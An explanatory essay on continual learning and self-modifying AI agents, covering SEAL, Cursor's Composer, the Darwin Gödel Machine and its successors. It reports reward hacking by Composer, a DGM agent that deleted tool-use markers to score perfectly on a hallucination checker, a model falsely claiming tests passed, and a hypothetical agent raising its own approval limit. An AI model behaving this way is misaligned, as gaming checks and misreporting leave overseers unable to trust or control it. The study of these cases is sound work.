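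Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) observe in *Nested Learning* that a normal Transformer has only two speeds. Its attention responds to every new token, while its stored knowledge never changes after training. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. They propose adding layers that update at speeds in between, for example one that changes every few hundred tokens and another that changes every few million. The faster layers adapt and forget quickly, while the slower ones hold longer-lasting knowledge. If a fast layer loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one.

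Behrouz and colleagues' model, Hope, combines this memory with a component that learns its own update rule. The tests covered learning a new language, adding new categories to a classifier, answering questions about new documents, finding facts in long texts and ordinary language modelling. They call the results promising and their models proofs of concept. Both descriptions seem fair, because none of these tests resembles a year of service, in which a model would also accumulate errors and outdated facts.

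### A model that writes its own lessons

Test-time training trains the model on the raw text. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite the text first. Their method, SEAL, asks the model to list a passage's implications. It then trains the model on this list, which the researchers call a self-edit, and tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage.

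The researchers also train the model to write better self-edits. For each practice passage, the model writes five, the software tries each one on a copy of the model, and the researchers keep the one that leads to the best answers. They then train the model to write self-edits more like those they kept.

The researchers tested SEAL with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on Wikipedia-based questions from the SQuAD benchmark. The table shows the share of correct answers when the model learned one passage at a time and 200 together.

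| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own list, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone produced almost no gain, so the rewriting matters. Practice adds less than the headline figure suggests, because with 200 passages, the lists the model wrote without practice account for 8.3 of the 11.1 points gained.

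On visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, SEAL also let the model choose its own training settings. The model succeeded in 72.5 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent without practice and none when it only saw the examples in its context window. But the test used only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that a good human-designed setup could solve.

The SEAL researchers then gave the model eight passages one after another and tested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its scores on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed. SEAL has no mechanism for preventing this decline, so the result is a baseline and doesn't show that self-training must cause forgetting. Still, the decline appeared within eight passages, perhaps as much as an office assistant would read in a morning.

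SEAL also depends on people. The model writes its own lessons, but during practice people have to supply questions with known answers, and the researchers decide what counts as having learned. Trying out a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

The single-weight example shows how the main remedies work. In replay, the developer mixes old examples with new ones. If A and B count equally, w settles at 2.5 and the loss on each is 2.25. A larger network can usually do better than this compromise, but the developer has to store or recreate old data for as long as the model keeps learning. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* proposes storing the model's own outputs instead of reference answers written by others, and leaves the rest of the training procedure unchanged. *CLaaS* (2026) replays a model's experience from deployment.

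Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that matter for old tasks. The developer adds a term such as 3(w − 4)² to B's loss, which moves the lowest point to w = 3.25. The loss there is 0.56 on A but 5.06 on B, so the model has kept the old task by barely learning the new one. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, sets a separate penalty for each weight according to how much the old tasks depend on it. This approach works best when different tasks depend on different weights.

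Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added module. In the example, w stays at 4 and the module adds −3 only during task B, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 and a perfect score on both tasks. The usual version for language models is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin grids. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 module has 131,072 weights, less than 1 percent as many. *CLaaS* cites evidence that LoRA reduces forgetting, but LoRA doesn't prevent it, since forgetting still occurred in SEAL, which used LoRA for its updates. The perfect score in the example depends on switching the module on for B and off for A, and a model that stores successive lessons in the same module loses that protection.

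Much of the recent progress has come from on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text written by someone else, which can move it far from its earlier behaviour. On-policy training mostly raises or lowers the probability of answers the model might already have given, so it tends to change the weights less. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) made this case for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and developers often have only a set of good examples.

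*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use such examples. The same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a question and an expert's worked answer, while the student is given only the question. The student writes a response, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42 percent of problems unaided and all of them as the teacher, so the student could improve by learning from the teacher. The teacher's predictions also stayed fairly close to the original model's. They differed by 0.68 units on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for a model trained to imitate the expert answers.

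One model taught three skills in turn kept each skill while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped as soon as training on the next one began. This is among the strongest results of 2026 for language models, although it covers only three skills.

Other work shows that on-policy training alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found very little forgetting in models that control robots, but only when on-policy reinforcement learning was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA. Removing any one of the three brought catastrophic forgetting back. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested models that reason about both images and text, and found catastrophic forgetting with both reinforcement learning and ordinary fine-tuning. Its tasks are newer and more varied than those in earlier studies,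 which may make them a harder test. On this evidence, developers can slow forgetting considerably but cannot yet rely on a model to keep learning new tasks indefinitely.

### Where the changed weights go

People use "a model that learns during use" for three different arrangements, which have very different consequences.

| What happens to the new weights | Who meets the change | How to undo it |
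|---|---|---|
| The software discards them after the session | One user, for one session | It happens automatically |
| The operator keeps them for one user or agent | That user or agent, in every session | Delete that user's module or weights |
| The developer puts them into a shared model | Every user | Return to an earlier version |

TTT-E2E belongs in the first row because each new document starts from the same saved weights, the ones testers examined. The model may still behave differently after 100,000 tokens than it did at the start, which is a reason to test long sessions as well as short ones.

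The second row is the clearest case of change within an individual, because two copies of one model would become different as they worked for different people. It is also the hardest to find in commercial use. In January 2026, Shenfeld and colleagues described AI systems as static after deployment, able to use retrieved text but not to update their weights. Small modules would make personal weights practical to store, and SEAL shows one way to train such modules. But companies have commercial reasons to keep everyone on the same weights.

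There is a documented deployment of the third arrangement at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how it retrains its coding model Composer on customers' use of it and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. The cycle goes like this:

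1. Customers work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Its software turns the customers' reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they keep the code that Composer wrote.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

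The short interval also keeps the training on-policy, or nearly so, because each version learns from data it produced itself. Cursor reports that, in a comparison on live users, 2.28 percent more of Composer's edits stayed in the customer's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These gains are small, and the company measured them itself. If the cycle ran without a break, it could produce about 1,750 versions a year. Even at two billion tokens each, that would be 3.5 trillion tokens, enough to make loss of plasticity a practical concern.

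Composer also learned two unwanted habits. Cursor at first threw out training examples in which the model had made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues say that without a fix the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Engineers noticed both habits and changed the rewards. Continued training on a badly designed reward was enough to produce both habits, without competition between rival models.

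Whether Composer changes by transformation or by replacement depends on what counts as the individual. If each set of weights is a separate model, Cursor replaces one frozen model with another every few hours, which makes the generations very short. If Composer is a single continuing system, it changes during its own existence, as Lewontin's stars do. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the choice between them greatly affects any estimate of how much AI change happens by replacement.

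If an agent learned the mistaken rule about prices in cents through test-time training, the rule would vanish at the end of the session. If the rule were stored in one user's personal weights, it would persist, and nobody could correct it by adding "electronics only" to a line of text. If a shared model retrained every five hours learned the rule, it could reach every customer by the evening.

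## Agents that rewrite their own code

Every agent also runs on ordinary program code, which engineers call its scaffold or harness. This code sends text to the model, carries out its tool calls, chooses what goes into the context window and decides when a task is finished. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes an agent as (θ, Σ), where the scaffold Σ consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Σ plays the same role as s in the earlier equations, so the equation for an agent that edits its notes, U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), also describes one that edits its scaffold while its model stays frozen. But s now includes some of the code that carries out the update U. A wrong edit to the scaffold can therefore affect every later edit, whereas a wrong price rule in a notes file affects the tasks that retrieve it.

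### From proof to testing

The best-known design for a self-rewriting program is theoretical. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a routine for solving problems, a routine for searching for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designer knows about the environment, and a utility function such as expected future reward. The machine generates possible rewrites, together with attempted proofs, until it can prove that

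expected utility of making this rewrite now > expected utility of leaving the code as it is

The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers everything the unmodified machine might do later, including finding a better rewrite, so a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for a larger gain. The machine can even change its utility function if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old one.

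Some changes are easy to prove useful, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine. But the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, which would rule out nearly every change to an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind ACE) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. The practical alternative is to make the change and test the edited agent on a benchmark.

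Replacing proof with testing matters for the Darwinian argument because it makes it easy to keep several versions of an agent. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and cannot reset the world to try again, so it overwrites itself only when it has a proof. Testing already requires an old version and a new one, tasks that both can attempt, and a rule for choosing between them, so keeping more than two versions takes little extra work.

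### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts with one simple coding agent. The agent has a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. **Choose a parent.** The software picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the records of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
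3. **Edit the code.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. **Test the child.** It first attempts 10 benchmark tasks, to check that it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects, the best performers go on to a further 140.
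5. **Add it to the archive.** Every child that can still edit code goes in, even if it scores worse than its parent. The software discards the rest.

The rule for choosing a parent gives each agent this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total. In an archive of three hypothetical agents, it works out like this:

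| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with many offspring | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Fairly good, no offspring yet | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| Weak, no offspring yet | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Zhang and colleagues wanted weak agents to keep a real chance of being selected for further edits, because a mediocre agent may contain an idea that proves useful several edits later. In their main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents.

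The agents cannot edit the archive, the selection rule or the benchmark. These are part of an outer program that the researchers wrote, and that program stays the same throughout.

### What the archive contributed

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the first one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Many of the improvements were ones a human engineer might have added, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, making several attempts at a task, and rejecting a solution that changed only the test files.

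The researchers also ran versions of DGM with parts removed. The Polyglot figures below come from a smaller set of tasks, so they differ from the full-benchmark scores.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
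| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made every edit, so that no agent modified itself, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. Without the archive of variants, it rose by only 3. On these figures, keeping and choosing among variants contributed more to the gain than self-modification did.

The comparison is a little unfair to the version without an archive. That version kept its newest agent as long as it could still edit code, even if it was worse than the last, so it lacked both a stock of older agents and a way to reject edits that hurt performance. An agent that undid its failed edits would probably have done better than 23 percent. The experiments also used older models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a better model should make fewer bad edits. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs of the full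 system only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3.

### A perfect score from removing the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context window held a long record of earlier work, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had not run any.

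To detect invented tool use automatically, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own prose, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn two points on each, one for not inventing tool use and one for actually using tools throughout. The final score was the average across the tasks, so 2.0 was perfect. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

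The run lasted 150 iterations. One agent, node 96, scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use, and methods tried later in the run included deleting invented tool calls from the output. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent. The last edit replaced the marked records with a tidier format that had no markers, so the checker found nothing, however many tool calls the model invented.

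A comment in the edited code describes the change as using a structured format instead of text markers, which would look like routine tidying. Nothing in the published account shows that the model set out to deceive the checker. No such intent was needed, because once the edit existed, node 114 ranked as the best agent in the archive on score alone, and people had to read the code to find out why. Hiding the checker had helped, since the researchers saw more of this behaviour when agents could read it, but the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers.

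This is the closest so far to a laboratory example of Hendrycks's third premise, that selection can favour a harmful trait nobody asked for. But it is a single sandboxed case, and the trait was a broken warning mechanism rather than selfishness. Selection also didn't produce the edit, though it would have rewarded it.

### Later systems and what they found

DGM is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding will also have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) and found only a weak connection. In DGM and in SICA, a similar system, the correlation between an agent's own score and the best result among its descendants was between 0.27 and 0.44. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA always has its best agent make the next edit, which is risky if that agent's descendants tend to stagnate.

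The Huxley-Gödel Machine, or HGM, judges an agent by its whole family:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants / tasks attempted by them

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Its family score is 12/30, or 40 percent. Agent B passes 4 of 10 and its two children pass 6 and 7, for a family score of 17/30, or 57 percent. HGM would usually pick B as the next parent, although A is the better coder. A's children inherit nearly all of its code but may still do badly, which Lewontin's conditions allow.

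With the same starting agent and a limit of 800 tests each, HGM solved 56.7 percent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and DGM solved 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. SICA reached 50.0 percent, but repeated errors stopped it from improving further after 360 tests. HGM's saving in computing time is more impressive, at 517 processor-hours against DGM's 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, HGM raised a stronger starting agent from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the improved agent scored 40.1 percent and the starting agent 34.8 percent. A leading human-designed agent with the same model scored 39.6 percent, about one task fewer than the improved agent.

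*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that do AI research. Its system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The new version replaces the current best only if it scores higher on data that the research agent never sees.

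In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a product that Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the company's product on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the tasks used for selection did not cover.

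The main run was self-improvement only in a loose sense, because the outer agent was the company's own human-designed product. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in that role. Over three runs each, it reached an average grade of 0.780 and the human-designed agent 0.782, a result they call inconclusive. There is no sign yet that the improved agents are better at improving agents, which a runaway process would require.

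The findings on cheating are more encouraging than DGM's. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-processor code, then checked whether the gains survived in real training programs. The share that did not survive fell from 55 percent for the first agent (about 21 of 38 cases) to 32 percent for the last (about 12 of 38). Nobody had selected for this directly. One reason may be that the last agent adds to its prompts a reminder that a private test will score each solution, but the researchers could not tell which rewrites were responsible.

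That agent also patched a scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed. The researchers present this as a repair, and it seems to have been one. But an agent that can edit its own test can also break it, as node 114 did.

### Whether the weights change

In all three systems, the underlying models' weights stay fixed. DGM's designers say that an agent could in principle rewrite its training scripts and train a new model, but they left this for future work because of the cost. The Decoder's *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision* describes HGM's edits as changing how the model operates, not what it knows. AIDE² used Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one, and updated neither. Srikanth and colleagues cite other recent work that adapts weights and scaffold together, so not all self-modifying systems keep their weights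 fixed.

Because the improvements are in the code, they can still help after the model is replaced. The best agent from DGM's SWE-bench run was developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers switched it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the initial agent using the same model. But the best agent from the Polyglot run gained only a little over one percentage point when they moved it to either Claude model. An assessor should test whether an agent's edits still help after a model swap rather than assume they do.

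### Many variants or one agent

No agent in DGM's archive ever changes. The step called self-modification produces a child with edited code and leaves the parent as it was. The archive changes over time because some agents have more children than others. This is variational change, and it meets Lewontin's three conditions: the agents' code differs, each child inherits its parent's code apart from the latest edit, and agents that score better tend to have more offspring. The edits are directed rather than random, but by Godfrey-Smith's standard that doesn't rule out selection. This all happens inside one project, and a customer who received only the best-scoring agent might see a single product that had improved itself.

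Other agents edit themselves in place. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own program as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its tools while working on a software problem. This change is transformational because it happens within a single agent's existence and does not require competing agents.

Suppose one of the purchasing agents has a line of code that requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $500. If the agent edits its own running code to raise the limit to $5,000, it weakens the safeguard immediately, without any competition between copies. Now suppose the developer instead generates 80 edited copies, scores them by how many deals they close, and releases the best. A copy with a higher limit may well win, because it loses less time waiting for managers. Better selection criteria would help in the second case,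 but in the first the operator would have to control what the agent can edit.

AIDE² falls between the two. It edits only its current best agent, but 92 of its 99 proposed rewrites failed to replace that agent. A strong model wrote them, and most still weren't improvements by the system's own measure. Some of the rejected rewrites may have been harmless or even useful, since the grades were noisy. But the result suggests that testing and rejection remain a large part of how such systems improve, even with better models than DGM had.

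### Questions for an assessor

The term "self-modifying" covers all of these arrangements, so an assessor needs four more facts about any system that claims it.

| | DGM | AIDE² | Gödel machine (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the old version kept? | Yes, if it can edit code | Yes | No guarantee, since a rewrite can replace everything |
| How many variants compete? | 80 new agents in the main run | 99 rewrites, each against the current best | None |
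| Who sets the test? | The researchers | The researchers | The designer, through the axioms and utility function |
| Who starts the new version? | A fixed outer program | A fixed outer program | The machine itself |

Keeping the old version lets people undo a bad edit and find out what the edit did. DGM's archive records the whole line of descent, so the researchers could trace node 114 to a particular change. Even with a full record, the resulting agent may be hard to understand. Srikanth and colleagues say their improved agents are complex and that some parts may be leftovers that do nothing.

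A search that tries more variants has more chances to find a good idea, but also more chances to find a flaw in the test. People set the test in both of the working systems in the table, but this offers less protection if the agent can edit something the test relies on, such as a marker or a scoring script. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the files the agent can write to and compare it with the files that affect the agent's score.

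In DGM and AIDE², an edited agent does nothing until a separate program starts it, so developers can have a person check it first and stop the process if necessary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor, DGM-Hyperagents, whose editing procedure can itself be edited. This lets the agent change more of the process, though an operator can still prevent it from changing the launch program. An agent that edits its code while running doesn't pause for a check unless someone builds that in.

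## Estimating how much AI change happens inside running systems

An agent can change while it stays in service through notes, weight updates and edits to its own code. To estimate how much AI change happens this way, an assessor first has to decide what counts as one AI system. A model lasts only as long as its weights stay the same, so every retrained version is a new individual. An agent with its memory can continue on a new model if the operator connects the same files to it. A product such as ChatGPT can continue after all its original parts have been replaced.

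The assessor then picks a trait and two dates. Between those dates, some members of the population gain or lose the trait while in service, and the operator removes some members and adds others. To make the estimate, the assessor compares the change that happens within members in service with the change that comes from removing and adding members.

### A hundred agents, counted three ways

Take the company with a hundred purchasing agents again. In January, 20 of them spend money without asking a manager, and by December 50 do. Three histories could lie behind the same rise:

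| | Agents that learned the trait | Agents retired and replaced by copies of agents that had it | Share of change within individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Replacement only | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| Mixed | 10 | 20 | 33% |

The last column is the net number of agents that gained the trait in service, divided by the total rise of 30. The gross numbers are worth recording too. If 25 agents learned to skip the manager and 15 others learned to ask, the net figure is still 10, but 40 agents changed. Growth also needs its own entry. If the company kept all its agents and added 60 copies of ones that don't ask, 80 out of 160 would have the trait, which is also 50 percent, even though no agent learned anything or retired.

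Suppose that in the mixed case the 20 agents that already had the trait run on model B and the other 80 on model A. The 20 replacements are copies of the agents on B, so they also run on B, and B's share rises from 20 to 40 percent. Neither model's weights change, so if we count models instead of agents, the within-individual share is zero. The spread of B accounts for 20 points of the trait's rise, but this count has no category for the ten agents on A that learned the trait.

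If the individual is the company's whole purchasing service, nothing has been replaced, and the share is 100 percent. The same events therefore give a share of one third, zero or 100 percent, depending on what counts as the individual.

A model swap causes a different problem. Suppose the company keeps every agent's files, moves all hundred agents from A to B, and 30 stop asking because B is bolder. If the assessor counts agents, this is change within individuals, since no agent retired, even though none of them learned anything. An assessor measuring learning has to separate it from upgrades that engineers install.

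For the Darwinian argument, the best thing to count as an individual is usually whatever people copy and retire as a unit, because selection can act on that unit. This is the agent if operators copy agents together with their memories, or the model if they copy only the weights and start each memory empty. Some designs fit neither case, such as Spark, a memory service that *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested on banking tasks. Spark keeps everything that agents learn in one store, which every connected agent can read. A lesson that reaches a hundred agents through that store is one event, and counting it as a hundred would badly inflate the estimate.

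### Selection among an agent's memories

The ten agents that learned went through transformational change, in Lewontin's sense, but the change inside each of them may still have been variational. Suppose one agent has two notes about small orders, "ask the manager first" and "orders under $50 can go straight through". The software retrieves whichever note has the better ratings, which in January is nearly always the first. Faster orders then earn better feedback, and by December the software nearly always retrieves the second. The agent behaves differently because the second note has displaced the first, though the wording of both is unchanged.

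Spark works in roughly this way. Agents report whether a retrieved entry was useful, and those reports feed a trust estimate that affects the entry's later ranking. Other parts of the software prune decayed entries, merge duplicates and derive new entries from clusters of related ones. The personal agents in *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) have a similar problem, because outdated entries compete with current ones for a place in the context window. Hermes+, the researchers' own agent framework, suppresses the old entry so that only the valid one appears.

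Ranking and pruning alone are only part of natural selection by Godfrey-Smith's standard, because nothing reproduces. Deriving new entries from older ones comes closer to natural selection, because the new entries resemble their sources and successful entries can supply material for more.

The lower level matters in practice because its criterion may differ from the company's. The company might choose which agents to copy by how accurate their accounts are, while the memory software rates notes higher if they speed up orders. To reverse the trend, the operator would then have to change how the software rates notes.

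### Gains from new models and gains from experience

Replacement is fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. By its mid-2026 count, 17 models had held the top place since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The lead has since changed again, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* listed GPT-6 Astra first at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1.

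The count overstates the number of important changes, because Epoch counts a new leader whenever the top estimated score rises, however slightly. For example, GPT-5.3 Codex scored about one point more than GPT-5.2 Pro, but the confidence interval around each score spans nine or ten points. The gains are clearer over longer periods. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 the following April, and their confidence intervals do not overlap.

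An index like this can't measure how much the same models would have improved with experience. Xue and colleagues point out that common agent benchmarks score each task in a fresh session. To compare the two sources of improvement, researchers have to vary the model and the memory separately.

Tablan and colleagues did this with 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agents had to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and each attempted every task four times. After a failure, the memory agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote itself a rule for next time. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

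| | Without memory | With memory built from corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 39.7% |

Going from Mistral without memory (top left) to Claude with memory (bottom right) adds 33.3 points. If the model swap comes first, it adds 18.4 points and memory adds the other 14.9, or 45 percent of the total. If memory comes first, it adds 10.6 points, or 32 percent. Claude gained more from memory than Mistral did, so memory's share depends on the order, and even a clean experiment gives a range.

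That range may be too high for ordinary work. The feedback was always correct, each task was attempted four times, and the researchers work for the company that makes Spark. When Mistral was told only whether it had succeeded, memory added 3.9 points rather than 10.6. The model swap added 18.4 points, so memory would account for about a sixth of the combined gain if the two gains simply added up. On the other hand, the averages include first attempts, when the memory was still empty. By the fourth attempt, Claude with memory solved 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26.

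In PAST-Bench, memory mattered more than the choice of model. Xue and colleagues ran seven models in the same agent framework through 204 short episodes, wiping the context window between sessions. Without saved memory, all seven scored between 0.49 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saved memory raised their scores by 0.13 to 0.24. But the researchers built these tasks so that the deciding fact or procedure usually came up in an earlier session, and a more capable model can't deduce, for example, a preference that the user mentioned last week. The seven models were also near-contemporaries, so the choice of model had less room to matter than it would in a comparison across several years. With one model held fixed, memory even lowered the score of a framework called Agent-Zero by 0.08.

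Editing the scaffold can also produce large gains without changing the model. *HarnessX* (2026) reports improvements in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 points on average. The weakest model usually gained most, the reverse of the pattern in the banking study. This may be because a better scaffold supplies steps a weak model leaves out, while using a memory well takes some judgement. The essay *When Memories Get Good* describes how Kimi K2.5 keeps bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignores it. If newer models generally use notes better, some of what looks like learning actually comes from replacing the model with a newer one.

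The evidence for weight updates is more mixed. In *RSIGym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve other models by editing their scaffolds or training them further. The more heavily trained candidate scored lower in eight of ten comparisons, and in the other two it gained a single task. But in one software engineering run, training raised the development score from 0.344 to 0.600 while the scaffold stayed the same.

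These results support rough bounds, though not a single percentage for all AI systems. If each model counts as an individual, the share of change that happens within individuals is close to zero, with Cursor's frequently retrained Composer arguably the one exception. For agents that start every session with an empty memory, the share is zero. For agents that keep their memory and depend on one organisation's rules and habits, change within individuals plausibly accounts for between a sixth and a half of the improvement around a single model change.

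Over a year, the lower end is more likely. A company may change models several times, while the benefits of memory don't keep growing at the same rate. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly condensed its notes. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of an agent with no memory. Replacing models therefore still accounts for most of the growth in AI capability.

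These figures all measure task success, but the Darwinian argument is about traits. A single note in memory could make an agent stop asking for approval without changing its success rate. The share of change that happens inside running systems could be much higher for such habits than for capability, but these experiments don't measure the share for habits.

### Common counting errors

Several mistakes can push an estimate far off in either direction:

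- Crediting the model with a gain that came from its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent inside Claude Code. Papers often present a difference of two to four points as a real advance between models.
- Assuming that the two contributions add up neatly. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that scaffolds lead to different strategies even when the model is the same. Codex CLI fixed the existing code directly in 82 percent of cases, and CORE-Agent in 49 percent. It concludes that the two effects are "not cleanly separable".
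- Calling it learning when an outsider made the change. In *HarnessX*, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote the scaffolds of other models. Those agents improved in the way Chrome did when Google sent out a patch.
- Forgetting that extra attempts also help. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that automatically improved scaffolds don't reliably beat simply sampling more answers on the same budget. It also notes that some projects report scores on the benchmark they used for the search.
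- Treating any gain with memory switched on as proof that the memory worked as intended. In PAST-Bench, the frameworks Hermes and nanobot both gained 0.13, but nanobot's logs gave weaker evidence that it had saved the right information and later read it.
- Reading a change at the top of a league table as a change in use. An older model can go on serving most customers for months after it loses the lead.
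- Switching individuals halfway through. An assessor who counts a model swap once as a replacement of models and again as a change in the agents will count the same event twice.

### Forecasts about continual learning

More AI change would happen inside running systems if models learned on the job as people do. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of this ability a huge bottleneck. He argued that large companies struggle to get human-like work out of language models more because the models lack basic abilities than because management is stuffy. According to a summary of the video version, he expects models to learn on the job as people do by 2032.

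Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more optimistic that August. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports, he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Patel's diagnosis has held up fairly well. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, May 2026) described a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where the gap between people and AI is widest. The economic side of the argument looks weaker. Transformer observes that language models had already taken over much of software engineering without this ability, and quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks they could transform the economy without it.

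Amodei's remark is too vague to be proved wrong. Recent progress in reducing forgetting is evidence for it, but in July 2026 Tablan and colleagues still described deployed agents as running on fixed weights that developers update infrequently, if at all.

Douglas named a year, which makes his forecast easier to grade, although "satisfying" is open to interpretation. He has a case if the standard is narrow. In February, Baseten (2026), which sells AI infrastructure, claimed that continual learning was "essentially solved" for specialised tasks with a fixed format, such as classification or data extraction. If the standard is a general assistant that keeps getting better at a job for months without losing any older skills, no published result by autumn 2026 appears to meet it. Unless that changes by the end of the year, the forecast will have been too early by this broader standard.

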